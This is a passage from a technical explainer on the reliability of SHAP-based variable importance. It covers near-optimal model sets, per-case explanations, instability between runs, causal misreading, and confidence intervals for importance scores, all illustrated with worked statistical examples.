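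In the same paper, Ning and colleagues revisit the reoffending data, where race had ranked second by mean absolute SHAP in a single model. Across 350 pooled near-optimal models, the average importance of race was slightly negative and its interval contained zero. Age had ranked last in the single model, but its importance across the pooled models was moderate and significant. They conclude that the importance of race in the single model was probably random noise.

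### Did the other models change the ranking, or did the new measure?

ShapleyVIC replaces one model with 350 and mean absolute SHAP with SAGE. The reoffending data allow a rough check of the switch to SAGE alone, because the predictors are almost uncorrelated. In a logistic regression with modest effects, a two-valued variable with coefficient b lowers the loss by about ½ × p(1 − p) × b² × q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases in one of the variable's two groups and p is the overall rate of the outcome, here 0.48.

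| Variable | Mean absolute SHAP | Approximate reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prior criminal history | 0.36 | 0.019 |
| Race | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| Juvenile criminal history | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Gender | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Current charge | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Age (20 or under) | 0.09 | 0.008 |

Measuring importance by loss moves race from second place to fourth and age from last to third, even in the fitted model alone. This measure squares the coefficient, which favors a rare variable with a large effect. The new order therefore comes more from the change of measure than from the other 349 models.

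Whether a variable is called "not significant" also depends heavily on the tolerance. A model that predicts only the overall rate has a loss of 0.692, and the six variables' reductions in the table add up to about 0.05. Five per cent of the remaining loss is about 0.03, which is more than half of that total. Removing any single variable raises the loss by less than 0.03. Dong and Rudin accordingly found near-optimal logistic models that did not rely on prior criminal history, the strongest predictor.

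The held-out sample also adds noise. It has only 721 people, so the reduction in loss due to race, about 0.005, has a standard error of about 0.004. Averaging over the 350 models can't remove this error, because they are all scored on the same people. The results are about as consistent with a small real association between race and recorded reoffending as with none.

### What the pooled average adds

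Simple algebra gives the effect of pooling in a linear regression. With absent variables filled in from their overall distribution, as the SAGE software does, the SAGE value of variable j is

b(j) × (2c(j) − m(j))

where c(j) is the covariance of the variable with the outcome and m(j) is its covariance with the model's predictions. In the best-fitting model the two covariances are equal, so the value is b(j) × c(j). That gives 0.39 for x1 and 0.23 for x2 in the two-predictor example.

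ShapleyVIC scatters the coefficients around their fitted values in the pattern of their sampling error. The positive and negative changes in b(j) cancel on average, leaving the extra loss of the scattered models, which the formula divides equally among the variables. With a 5 per cent tolerance and all near-optimal models weighted equally, each variable loses 0.0125, and the averages become 0.38 and 0.22.

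Pooling subtracts the same amount from every variable's value, so the order doesn't change. If a sample of 200 rows gives x2 the larger coefficient, the pooled ranking also puts x2 first, so it is wrong in the same 33 per cent of samples. This result is exact only for least squares with equal weights and signed SAGE values, but logistic regression behaves similarly near its best fit. This helps explain why pooling barely moved creatinine. The 350 models are useful because they show the spread of the values, which a single model can't provide.

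### Negative values and the VIF rule

Step 5 rests on Ning and colleagues' hypothesis that large negative SAGE values of highly correlated variables are artefacts, and that these variables may still be important. The example partly supports this. In a near-optimal model with coefficients of −0.2 for x1 and 1.0 for x2, the SAGE values are −0.16 and 0.74. The value for x1 is negative because x1 is positively correlated with the outcome but has a negative coefficient, which offsets some of the large coefficient of x2. Calling x1 irrelevant would be a mistake, because the model does use it.

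Dropping the sign creates other problems. The two values no longer add up to the model's reduction in loss of 0.58, because their absolute values sum to 0.90. A variable whose values scatter around zero also gets a positive average, just as a useless variable gets a positive mean absolute SHAP. And because the sign is dropped only above the VIF threshold, a variable with a VIF of 1.9 can have negative importance but one with a VIF of 2.1 can't.

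This affects the creatinine result, because creatinine is one of the eleven variables with a VIF above 2. Its high rank in 19 models may come from large positive or large negative values. If those models had only moved weight from blood urea nitrogen to creatinine, blood urea nitrogen should have dropped in the ranking, but the paper mentions a drop only for haemoglobin and haematocrit. A possible explanation is that the two kidney markers have large coefficients of opposite sign, which would raise both absolute values. Checking this would require the coefficients from the 19 models, because the published ranks don't show their signs.

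Ning and colleagues describe the rule as pragmatic and say that its use on other data needs investigation. The rule's threshold of 2 is much lower than the usual warning levels of 4 and 10, so the rule will apply in many ordinary datasets.

### How the models are sampled

The prediction interval depends on which models enter the sample. Halving the tolerance would narrow the spread between models by roughly 30 per cent, and some of the five non-significant variables in the intensive-care study might then become significant. Ning and colleagues call a tolerance of 5 per cent acceptable but do not derive it from the clinical problem.

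A 5 per cent limit is loose for a study of this size. With 17,000 patients and a death rate of 8.7 per cent, it lets the total log loss rise by probably around 200, and by 250 at most. A 95 per cent confidence region for the 22 coefficients, including the intercept, allows a rise of 17. The near-optimal set is therefore more than three times as wide as the confidence region in every direction. This is also why the random factor in step 2 had to be far above 1, and Ning and colleagues report settings of 80 and 20.

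Nobody knows how well 350 draws represent a set with 22 dimensions. Dong and Rudin instead approximate the near-optimal logistic models with an ellipsoid that they refine by repeated sampling. Ning and colleagues found that their approach explored a wider range when collinearity was strong, though it may lose the statistical guarantees that hold for the full set. According to *VAR* (2025), software can now list every near-optimal model for decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. For rule lists and neural networks, researchers still rely on incomplete samples.

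ShapleyVIC has nevertheless proved useful for choosing variables. Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores*, used it to choose variables for a score predicting death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. It excluded 20 of 41 candidates as non-significant. A score built on the six top-ranked variables performed about as well as a 16-variable score built on a random forest's ranking, with areas under the curve of 0.756 and 0.759 respectively (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The advantage was mainly convenience, since a six-variable score from the random forest also reached 0.756 after one variable was replaced by hand.

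### Models of other kinds

All 350 models in the intensive-care study are logistic regressions on the same 21 variables, without curves or interactions. Their spread therefore does not show how much the SHAP values might differ in a tree ensemble that predicts equally well. SHAP values can differ substantially between classes of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and traces the remaining disagreement between their SHAP values to the class of model.

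Extending the method to neural networks requires a more ad hoc procedure, because they have no convenient covariance matrix to sample from. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* describes a version that trains networks under penalties of different strengths, trains them a little further on subsets of the data, such as one age band at a time, and discards those with too high a loss. It also replaces SAGE with mean absolute SHAP. In a study of 30-day mortality among 46,318 emergency patients in Singapore, the pooled ranking differed only slightly from the ordinary SHAP ranking of the best network. The intervals again depend partly on the analyst's choices, because the training procedure affects which networks enter the sample.

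*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that explanations of near-optimal neural networks often gave importance to different inputs, even when the networks predicted the same class for the same case. Loosening the accuracy threshold admitted more models but hardly changed how much their explanations agreed, particularly on image data, so a tighter threshold does not necessarily make the explanations agree.

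### Keeping only what all the models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) summarises a set of near-optimal models without averaging them. It keeps a statement such as "x1 matters more than x2" only if it holds in every model in the set. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of variables have no ranking.

In one example, five neural networks were trained on data in which x1 and x2 play exactly symmetric roles. For one symmetric case, the SHAP values of the averaged network were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, and four of the five networks ranked x2 first. The network that ranked x1 first had the second-lowest test error. An average or a majority vote would have placed x2 above x1 despite their symmetric roles, but all five networks ranked both above the other two variables.

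One unusual model can exclude a true statement from the partial order, so the tolerance matters even more than it does for an average. In the two-predictor example, the partial order ranks x1 above x2 only if the tolerance is below 0.1 per cent. At 5 per cent, it leaves the pair unranked, however many rows the analyst collects.

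## What do SHAP values for single cases add to the average?

A ranking reduces the SHAP values of thousands of cases to one number per variable. The SHAP values for single cases also show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, at which of its values it does so, and for how many people. However, each SHAP value is affected by the estimation error of the fitted model, and it describes the model's output, not what would happen to the person if the variable changed.

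### Three variables with the same score

A logistic regression that predicts death in hospital might include a condition that 10 per cent of patients have and that adds 2 to the log-odds of death. The condition adds 0.2 on average across all patients, so its SHAP value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for patients who have it and −0.2 for everyone else. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36.

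A standard normal predictor with a coefficient of 0.45 has the same score, since 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. It matters moderately for almost everyone, but its SHAP value reaches 1.8 in absolute value for only about 6 patients in 100,000. A third predictor, also standard normal, has a U-shaped effect. It adds 0.37x² to the log-odds, so both low and high values are dangerous. Its score is also 0.36. For a patient two standard deviations below the mean on both predictors, the SHAP value is −0.9 for the straight-line predictor and +1.1 for the U-shaped one.

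| | Condition in 10% of patients | Straight line | U shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the SHAP values | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Distance from 5th to 95th percentile | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Patients with a SHAP value above 1 in size | 10% | 3% | 5% |

*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) proposes the variance as an alternative score. Because the variance squares the values, it favours variables with a few large effects. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) suggest the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which they call the typical range. This range misses rare conditions. If only 4 per cent of patients had a condition, both percentiles would fall among the patients without it and the typical range would be zero.

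Okeson and colleagues compared several ways of summarising SHAP values across people, using a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by the range of its SHAP values, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third, with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.73, but was among the three most influential variables for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute SHAP, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34 per cent.

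They also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the standard ranking in their work. Seven of them then looked at a model's standard bar chart, followed by charts of all the alternative scores. The extra charts made them less sure that they understood the model, and helped one spot a group of patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20. This is weak evidence that extra scores improve understanding, because only seven people saw the charts and all saw them in the same order, but the case for looking beyond the average doesn't depend on it.

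### The plot of all cases

The usual way to see the separate values is a summary plot, or beeswarm plot, which has one row per variable and one dot per case. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it along with the dependence plot. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the variable's value is high or low. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values.

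In such a plot, the condition from the example would form a tall pile just left of zero and a smaller one far to the right. The straight-line predictor would form a single symmetric cloud that changes colour steadily from one end to the other. The U-shaped predictor would have both extreme colours on the right and the middle colour on the left.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) plotted each person's SHAP values from a boosted tree model of deaths among 14,407 Americans. The model used 79 variables from a health survey in the early 1970s. Many medical tests had long tails to the right because they hardly affected the prediction for most people but raised the predicted risk sharply for a few. A University of Washington account gives high blood protein as an example. The rare, large effects were all towards higher risk, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude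 that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

Creatinine shows the same pattern in the intensive-care study. It ranked only 14th of 21 predictors, although high levels strongly affected some predictions. Ning and colleagues say the statistical significance of this effect is unknown.

A beeswarm plot shows the SHAP values of single cases, but by default it still orders the variables by mean absolute SHAP value and shows only the top ten. It can therefore leave out a rare but dangerous condition. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead, but then a single outlier can put a variable at the top.

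### Thresholds and interactions

A dependence plot shows one variable in more detail. Each dot is again a case, with the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For a linear model with marginal SHAP, the dots form a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. A bend or step in the dots shows where the model's prediction starts to change faster. A second model by Lundberg and colleagues uses data from 10,745 clinic visits to predict kidney failure within four years. In that model, predicted risk starts to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125 mmHg.

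In a linear model, a variable's SHAP value is zero at the variable's mean, whatever its coefficient, so the point where the dots cross zero is not a threshold of this kind. If the average systolic pressure in a dataset is 135, the SHAP values change sign at 135, and in a sicker population they would change sign somewhere else. The crossing point shows where the variable starts to move predictions above or below the model's average, not where danger begins.

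Vertical spread means that the same value of a variable gets different SHAP values in different people. Lundberg and colleagues found that a systolic pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones. They divide each SHAP value into the variable's own effect and its interactions with each other variable. This division showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about age 60. The summary plot could not show that, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

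SHAP's documentation for the *scatter plot* likewise treats vertical spread as a sign of interactions. That is right for marginal SHAP, but in path-dependent TreeSHAP, the default in the software that Lundberg and colleagues describe, correlation alone can produce the spread. In the earlier example of a tree that predicts x1 + x2, the two variables do not interact, but a case with x2 = 1 gets a SHAP value for x2 of 0.3 if x1 is 1 and 0.7 if x1 is 0. Separating out the interaction values doesn't solve this, because the method assigns the pair an interaction of −0.4 when both are 1. Some of the spread at 180 mmHg may therefore come from the correlation between age and blood pressure. An analyst can check by recomputing the plot with marginal SHAP.

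The shape of a dependence plot also varies between refits. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* (2026), a study of recovery after fracture surgery, fitted 50 models by repeated cross-validation and averaged each patient's SHAP values over the ten models not trained on that patient. The researchers read thresholds only from variables whose rank was stable across the 50 fits. This is more careful than plotting one model, but any two of the models shared most of their training patients, so the average still carries the errors of that one sample.

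### The error of a single value

In a linear model, a predictor's SHAP value for a case is the coefficient times the case's distance from the predictor's mean, so its standard error is the coefficient's standard error times the same distance. This treats the mean as known, which makes little difference for cases far from it. In the two-predictor example with 200 rows, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.23, and their sum has a standard error of 0.07. The table gives the resulting SHAP values, plus or minus one standard error.

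| Case (x1, x2) | x1 | x2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.23 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| (2, 2) | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 0.60 ± 0.45 | 1.60 ± 0.14 |

The cases that stand out in a plot have the least certain SHAP values in absolute terms. For the rare condition, the error is nine times as large for a patient who has it as for one who doesn't, because the first is 0.9 from the mean and the second is 0.1. For the case at (2, 2), the data support saying that x1 and x2 together raise the prediction by about 1.6, but they hardly support saying that x1 is the main reason, since x2 would get the larger value in a third of samples.

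In a linear model, a variable's SHAP value is its coefficient times the case's distance from the mean. Dividing that value by its standard error cancels the distance and leaves the coefficient's t-statistic in every case, here about 2.2 for x1 and 1.3 for x2. A 95 per cent interval for the SHAP value therefore excludes zero either for every case or for none (apart from cases exactly at the mean), so looking at single cases adds no evidence that a variable matters.

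In models with curves and interactions, the data may determine a variable's effect in one region but not in another. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) describes Bayesian models that give a 95 per cent credible interval for each case's SHAP value, and calculates the share of cases whose interval excludes zero. Its simulations used correlations of only 0.3 between variables, much weaker than the collinearity at issue here.

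For other models, the direct approach is to refit on bootstrap samples and recompute the case's SHAP values each time. A review of cancer prediction from health records, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommends reporting intervals from such refits with each patient's explanation. These intervals can be wide. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared bootstrap models of the Framingham heart data and found that one ranked diastolic and systolic pressure as its two most important predictors, while others ranked them near the bottom. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals that need no refitting. Within a single case, the variables with longer intervals tend to be those whose SHAP values vary more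 across bootstrap refits. This helps identify the less reliable parts of an explanation, but it doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

### Different explanations for the same prediction

SHAP values can change even when the model and the case stay the same, because most software approximates the Shapley formula with a random sample of background rows, and often of coalitions as well. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of this sampling with the effect of retraining the model.

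They used two separate random seeds. In one set of runs they changed the model's seed, so that the explanations came from different trained models. In the other they kept one trained model and changed only the explainer's seed. Each set had five runs, and for every test case they compared all ten pairs of runs. They did this for five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, and mostly with 100 background rows. There were four datasets:

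| Data | Rows | Variables | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Usually the model |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Usually the model |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | The explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | The explainer |

With a few hundred rows, retraining can produce a noticeably different model. With tens of thousands, the retrained models are more alike, so the explainer's noise is easier to see. The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Explanations that differ between two trained models may both be correct, each for its own model. But if two runs of the explainer on the same model differ, at least part of the difference is approximation error, which more computing can reduce.

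The largest disagreements came from the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment. With the trained model fixed, two runs had different top variables in 42.9 per cent of comparisons, and 68 per cent of applicants had more than one top variable over the five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, the top variable differed in about 4 and 6 per cent of comparisons respectively.

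The linear formula helps to explain the difference. In marginal SHAP, the mean in the formula is taken over the background rows. With 100 rows, it has a standard error of 0.1 for a standardised variable, which adds an error of 0.05 to the SHAP value of x1 in every case. That is trivial next to the 0.45 from the coefficient for the case at (2, 2), but it is enough to reorder the SHAP values of a case near the average, which are around 0.05. In Give Me Some Credit only 6.7 per cent of borrowers have the bad outcome, so most applicants probably have a low predicted risk and small, similar SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues suggest much the same reason, and it fits their finding that confident predictions on these data could have less stable explanations than uncertain ones.

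Using more background rows reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three variables differed, from 49 per cent with 100 rows to 19 per cent with 1,600. On the small Diabetes dataset, using all the training rows as background removed nearly all the disagreement. For tree models, TreeSHAP also avoids the coalition sampling, because it computes the values exactly. Hwang and colleagues used slower general-purpose explainers for every model to make the comparison fair, so their figures for trees overstate the disagreement an analyst using TreeSHAP would see.

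An explanation can be stable across runs and still be a poor approximation of the one computed with the full training data. Summarising the background data by clustering, a common shortcut, gave almost the same explanation in every run. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three variables differed from the full-data ones in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random samples of 100 rows.

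The paper's opening example is a loan applicant from German Credit to whom the model gives a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Two runs on the same model gave top-three lists with no variable in common. This case is extreme. Hwang and colleagues report that the median applicant had three variables that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. For the first applicant, the prediction is about 0.64 above the 0.30 base rate of bad risks, an average of 0.04 for each of the 16 variables. The largest median SHAP value was only 0.055. The values were so even that there was no clear main reason for the prediction, and any list of three would have been misleading, however precisely the software computed it.

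### What would happen if the variable changed

SHAP values for a case like the loan applicant's don't show which variables to change, though people often read them that way. They don't even show how changing a variable would affect the model's prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, a positive SHAP value does not imply that raising the variable would raise the prediction. For example, the U-shaped predictor has a SHAP value of +1.1 at two standard deviations below the mean, but raising it towards the mean lowers the predicted risk. A model can also use a variable whose SHAP value is zero everywhere, so a value of zero does not show that changing the variable would leave the prediction the same.

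The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a flexible class, so it doesn't mean that SHAP values mislead in most practical cases. In a linear model, an analyst can recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the SHAP value by the predictor's distance from its mean. For any other model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and looking at the new prediction.

SHAP values for single cases still describe only the model's response, which can be far from the effect on a person. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP creator Scott Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew the true effects, and trained a boosted tree model to predict who would renew. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew and those with larger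 discounts were less likely. In the simulation, however, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and discounts had a small positive one. Customers who needed the product more both reported more bugs and renewed more often, and the sales staff gave discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave. The model had no measure of need, so the other variables stood in for it.

Advertising also had no effect on renewal, but it ranked among the top three variables. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded. Both of these did affect renewal, so the model could use advertising as a stand-in for them. Because of this collinearity, a company relying on the SHAP values would have wasted money on advertising. The SHAP values were accurate for the health of the economy, which was unrelated to the other predictors and to anything unmeasured.

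If the predictors affect each other, even a correct model's SHAP values may not show what changing one of them would do. Suppose that in the two-predictor example x1 causes x2, so that raising x1 by 1 raises x2 by 0.95. The outcome then rises by 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.785. If instead x2 causes x1, raising x1 leaves x2 unchanged and the outcome rises by 0.5. The data and the SHAP values look the same in both cases. *FADO* (2026) notes in a footnote that the result equating marginal SHAP with the effect of an intervention holds only when no variable in the model causes another. Blood pressure, kidney function and blood chemistry all affect each other, so a doctor can't use a patient's SHAP values to decide which of them to treat.

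## What error bars exist for SHAP, and what do they cover?

A mean absolute SHAP score contains error from at least five sources, and no available error bar covers all of them. Most show how precisely the software summarised one fitted model. When predictors are collinear, the error in that summary can be many times smaller than the change in the score from refitting the model on a new training sample.

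### Five sources of error

The table lists each source and its size in the two-predictor example with 200 rows, where the score of x1 is 0.40 at the true coefficients.

| Source of error | Effect on the score of x1 | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | None, because x1 adds the same amount to every coalition | Exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP remove it; standard errors for KernelSHAP and SAGE measure it |
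| Background data | Below 0.01 with 100 background rows | More background rows reduce it; repeated runs with new rows measure it |
| Cases averaged | Standard error of 0.021 with 200 cases | The standard error over the cases |
| Training sample and seed | Standard deviation of 0.18 | Bootstrap refits with new seeds; population Shapley intervals, for a related measure |
| Choice among near-optimal models | Anything from 0 to 0.97 at a tolerance of 5 per cent | Pooling over many such models, as in ShapleyVIC |

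TreeSHAP is exact only in the sense that, for a given set of trees, it evaluates the Shapley formula without sampling coalitions. If two training runs produce different trees, their exact SHAP values can still rank the variables differently.

Repeated permutations are similarly limited. Permutation importance depends on a random shuffle of a column, so analysts shuffle it several times and average the results. The model and the test rows stay the same, so the spread of the results measures only the variation from shuffling.

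Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which describes an R package for importance measures, distinguish three quantities an analyst may want to estimate: a variable's importance in a single fitted model, its typical importance in the models that a training procedure produces from samples of a given size, and its importance in the true regression function. An error bar is useful only if it applies to the quantity the analyst wants. A correct error bar for a single model can give almost no information about the true function.

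### Why the easy formula misleads

Mean absolute SHAP is an average over cases, so the textbook standard error of an average seems to apply. This is the standard deviation of the absolute SHAP values divided by the square root of the number of cases. In the two-predictor example, the absolute SHAP values of x1 have a standard deviation of 0.30 across 200 cases, so the standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.36 to 0.44.

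If the analyst collected new samples of 200 rows and refitted the regression each time, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.80 × 0.23, or 0.18, more than eight times the formula's standard error. The formula's interval would contain the true score of 0.40 in only about 18 per cent of samples. Explaining more cases with the same fitted model makes the mismatch worse. With 20,000 cases, the formula's standard error falls to 0.002, but the coefficient still comes from 200 training rows.

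The effect on the ranking is more serious, because the formula makes nearly every order look certain. The table shows how often the difference in importance between the two predictors would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The upper row compares the absolute SHAP values of x1 and x2 case by case in one fitted model. The lower row uses the standard deviation (0.36) of the gap between the scores across refits.

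| Source of the standard error | Declares x1 more important (correct) | Declares x2 more important (wrong) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in one fitted model | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Refits on new samples | 7% | 1% | 93% |

With a single sample of 200 rows, SHAP values reverse the true order of the predictors 33 per cent of the time, and almost all of these reversals are significant in the test on one model. The test is correct about the fitted model, whose predictions do change more with x2, but most readers would take the result as a finding about the predictors.

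### SAGE's standard error

The SAGE algorithm reports a variance for its estimates, but only for a fixed model. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the SAGE values of one trained model f. The algorithm estimates these values by drawing random orders of the variables and filling in the absent ones from background data. After n iterations, the variance of an estimate is about σ²/n, where σ² is a constant for each variable that the algorithm estimates as it runs. Because n counts iterations, an analyst can make the standard error as small as desired by running the algorithm longer, without collecting new data.

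Covert and colleagues suggest stopping the SAGE algorithm when the largest standard error falls below a small proportion, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the largest and smallest SAGE values. In the two-predictor example, the SAGE values are 0.39 for x1 and 0.23 for x2, so the 1 per cent threshold is a standard error of 0.0016. Across refits on new samples of 200 rows, the SAGE value of x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly a hundred times that threshold.

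The variance also leaves out some of the error for the fixed model. The proof that the estimates converge assumes an arbitrarily large dataset, but the intensive-care study had 3,000 held-out patients. The algorithm reuses these patients as it runs, so its standard error shrinks towards zero even though another 3,000 patients would give somewhat different values. The proof also requires many background draws at each step. With few draws, noise in the average prediction raises the measured loss on average, and the variance does not include this bias.

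Burk and colleagues include SAGE in their package but leave out its intervals as a method of statistical inference because "their coverage is unclear".

KernelSHAP computes SHAP values as the coefficients of a weighted regression, and Covert and Lee later showed how to estimate their variance. Mean absolute SHAP also has a standard error over cases. SAGE is more convenient because its software reports an error by default. The standard errors for mean absolute SHAP and SAGE don't include the variation that would come from training the model on a different sample.

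### Refitting on bootstrap samples

The direct way to account for variation in the training sample is to simulate new samples. The analyst draws 200 rows with replacement from the original 200, refits the model with a new random seed, recomputes the scores on a fixed set of cases, and repeats this several hundred times. The middle 95 per cent of the scores form an interval. For a typical sample in the two-predictor example, the interval for x1 would run from about 0.04 to 0.76, which matches the interval from the regression coefficients.

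Analysts may also want to report how often x1 ranks first among the refits. This share is not the probability that x1 really has the larger effect, because the bootstrap samples are drawn from the original sample and reproduce its errors. If the original sample gives the true coefficients, x1 ranks first in 67 per cent of the refits. The share rises to 93 per cent if the estimated difference between the coefficients is one standard error too high, and falls to 29 per cent if it is one standard error too low. A share near 100 per cent is evidence for the order, but a share between 29 and 93 per cent is normal for a pair that 200 rows can't separate.

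Taking absolute values also inflates the scores, so x2 averages 0.14 over many samples even if it has no effect on the outcome. Bootstrap refits add more scatter around each estimated coefficient, which raises the average score across refits to 0.20. The lower end of the interval is always above zero because absolute values can't be negative. An analyst who takes an interval that excludes zero as a sign of importance would find every variable important. Averaging the signed SHAP values across refits before taking absolute values, as DASH does, removes the additional 0.06 but not the original 0.14.

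For measures based on prediction error, Burk and colleagues offer a corrected t-test. It repeatedly splits the data into training and test rows, refits the model, and computes the importance on the test rows. The training sets overlap heavily, so dividing the variance of the results by the number of splits would make the error look too small. The correction, which Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003, replaces 1/J, where J is the number of splits, with

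1/J + (number of test rows)/(number of training rows).

With 25 splits and 90 per cent of the rows used for training, the variance multiplier is 0.151 instead of 0.04, which nearly doubles the standard error. The package warns users who run fewer than 10 resampling iterations. It does not cover mean absolute SHAP, which measures the predictions, not their error.

### Population Shapley intervals

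Refitting describes what one training procedure tends to produce. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, aim at the population instead. For each subset of variables, they ask how well the best possible prediction from those variables alone would perform, for example by its R². They then divide the performance of the full set among the variables by the Shapley formula. The result does not depend on any particular model, although estimating it requires many of them:

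1. Draw about as many subsets of variables as there are rows, or a small multiple of that number, with probabilities that come from the Shapley formula.
2. Fit a separate model to each distinct subset.
3. Measure each model's performance on rows that it was not trained on.
4. Compute every variable's share with a weighted regression of performance on membership of the subsets.

The variance of a share has two parts, one from sampling rows and one from sampling subsets. If the analyst draws γ times as many subsets as there are rows, the subset part is proportional to 1/γ, so drawing more subsets shrinks it toward zero but leaves the row part unchanged. The computation is manageable because the sampling probabilities favour subsets with very few or nearly all of the variables, so the same subsets come up repeatedly.

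Williamson and Feng tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 4,000 rows. Each dataset had 200 variables, three of which affected the outcome. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals rose to 95 per cent as the samples grew, and the estimates correlated better with the true shares than mean absolute SHAP did. But the strongest correlation between any two variables was 0.7, which corresponds to a VIF of about 2, so the simulation is little evidence of how the method performs on a pair like x1 and x2.

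They also predicted deaths in hospital from 4,000 intensive-care records in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the database in the main clinical study. The 37 variables have more than 100 billion subsets, but the method needed models for only 119 of them and took two hours. They ran it once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The rank agreement between the two runs (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.71, compared with 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP. This is good evidence that the measure depends less on the type of model than mean absolute SHAP does, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because both runs used the same patients and would share their sampling errors. The intervals were wide.

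In the two-predictor example, x1 and x2 together explain 38.5 per cent of the variance of y. The population shares are 19.7 points for x1 and 18.8 for x2, and estimates of each from 200 rows have a standard error of about 3 points. The shares are nearly equal because either predictor can almost replace the other. The estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 2 points, while the true gap is only about 1, and with least-squares fits the estimated order reverses in about a third of samples. The method does not rank the pair better than SHAP, but its intervals show the uncertainty.

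If a variable has no importance, the part of its variance that comes from the rows is zero and the usual interval is not valid, so Williamson and Feng split the sample to test for zero importance. They also doubt that valid inference is possible for a single person's values. The shares measure how much variables contribute to prediction in the population, so they don't show which variables a hospital's existing model uses.

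### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

No inference procedure for mean absolute SHAP itself existed when Williamson and Feng wrote their paper, but Whitehouse and colleagues gave one in 2026. It estimates the mean absolute marginal SHAP value of the true regression function, so its intervals are not intervals for the fitted model's value.

The plug-in estimate of a predictor's mean absolute SHAP value uses a fitted model in place of the true function. Whitehouse and colleagues show that this estimate is biased unless the fitted model approaches the true function faster than is generally possible. For a useless x2, whose true score is 0, the bias is 0.14 with 200 rows and 0.014 with 20,000. The bias shrinks at the same rate as the random error, so more data never makes it negligible by comparison. Flexible models usually approach the true function more slowly than a correctly specified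 regression does, which makes the bias worse.

Their correction works with pairs of rows. One row supplies the case X, and the other supplies the background values X′ and an outcome Y′. For each pair, they compute

g(φ(X)) + γ(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′) × [Y′ − μ(X′)]

and average the results over all pairs. Here μ is the estimated regression function, φ is an estimate of the SHAP value at each X, and ψ is the Shapley formula with the absent values taken from X′. The function g is a smooth version of the absolute value, and γ is its slope.

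The middle term corrects errors in the estimated SHAP values. The last term uses actual outcomes to correct errors in the regression function. Where that function is too low, the residuals Y′ − μ(X′) are positive on average, and the weight α converts them into a correction to the score. If all the estimates were perfect, both terms would average zero. When the estimates are slightly wrong, the terms cancel the main part of the resulting error. The analyst has to estimate φ, μ, γ and α on separate rows.

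The smoothing deals with the kink in the absolute value. The slope of |u| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny error in a SHAP value near zero can reverse the correction. Many SHAP values may be close to zero, since a variable often matters for only part of a population. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore use

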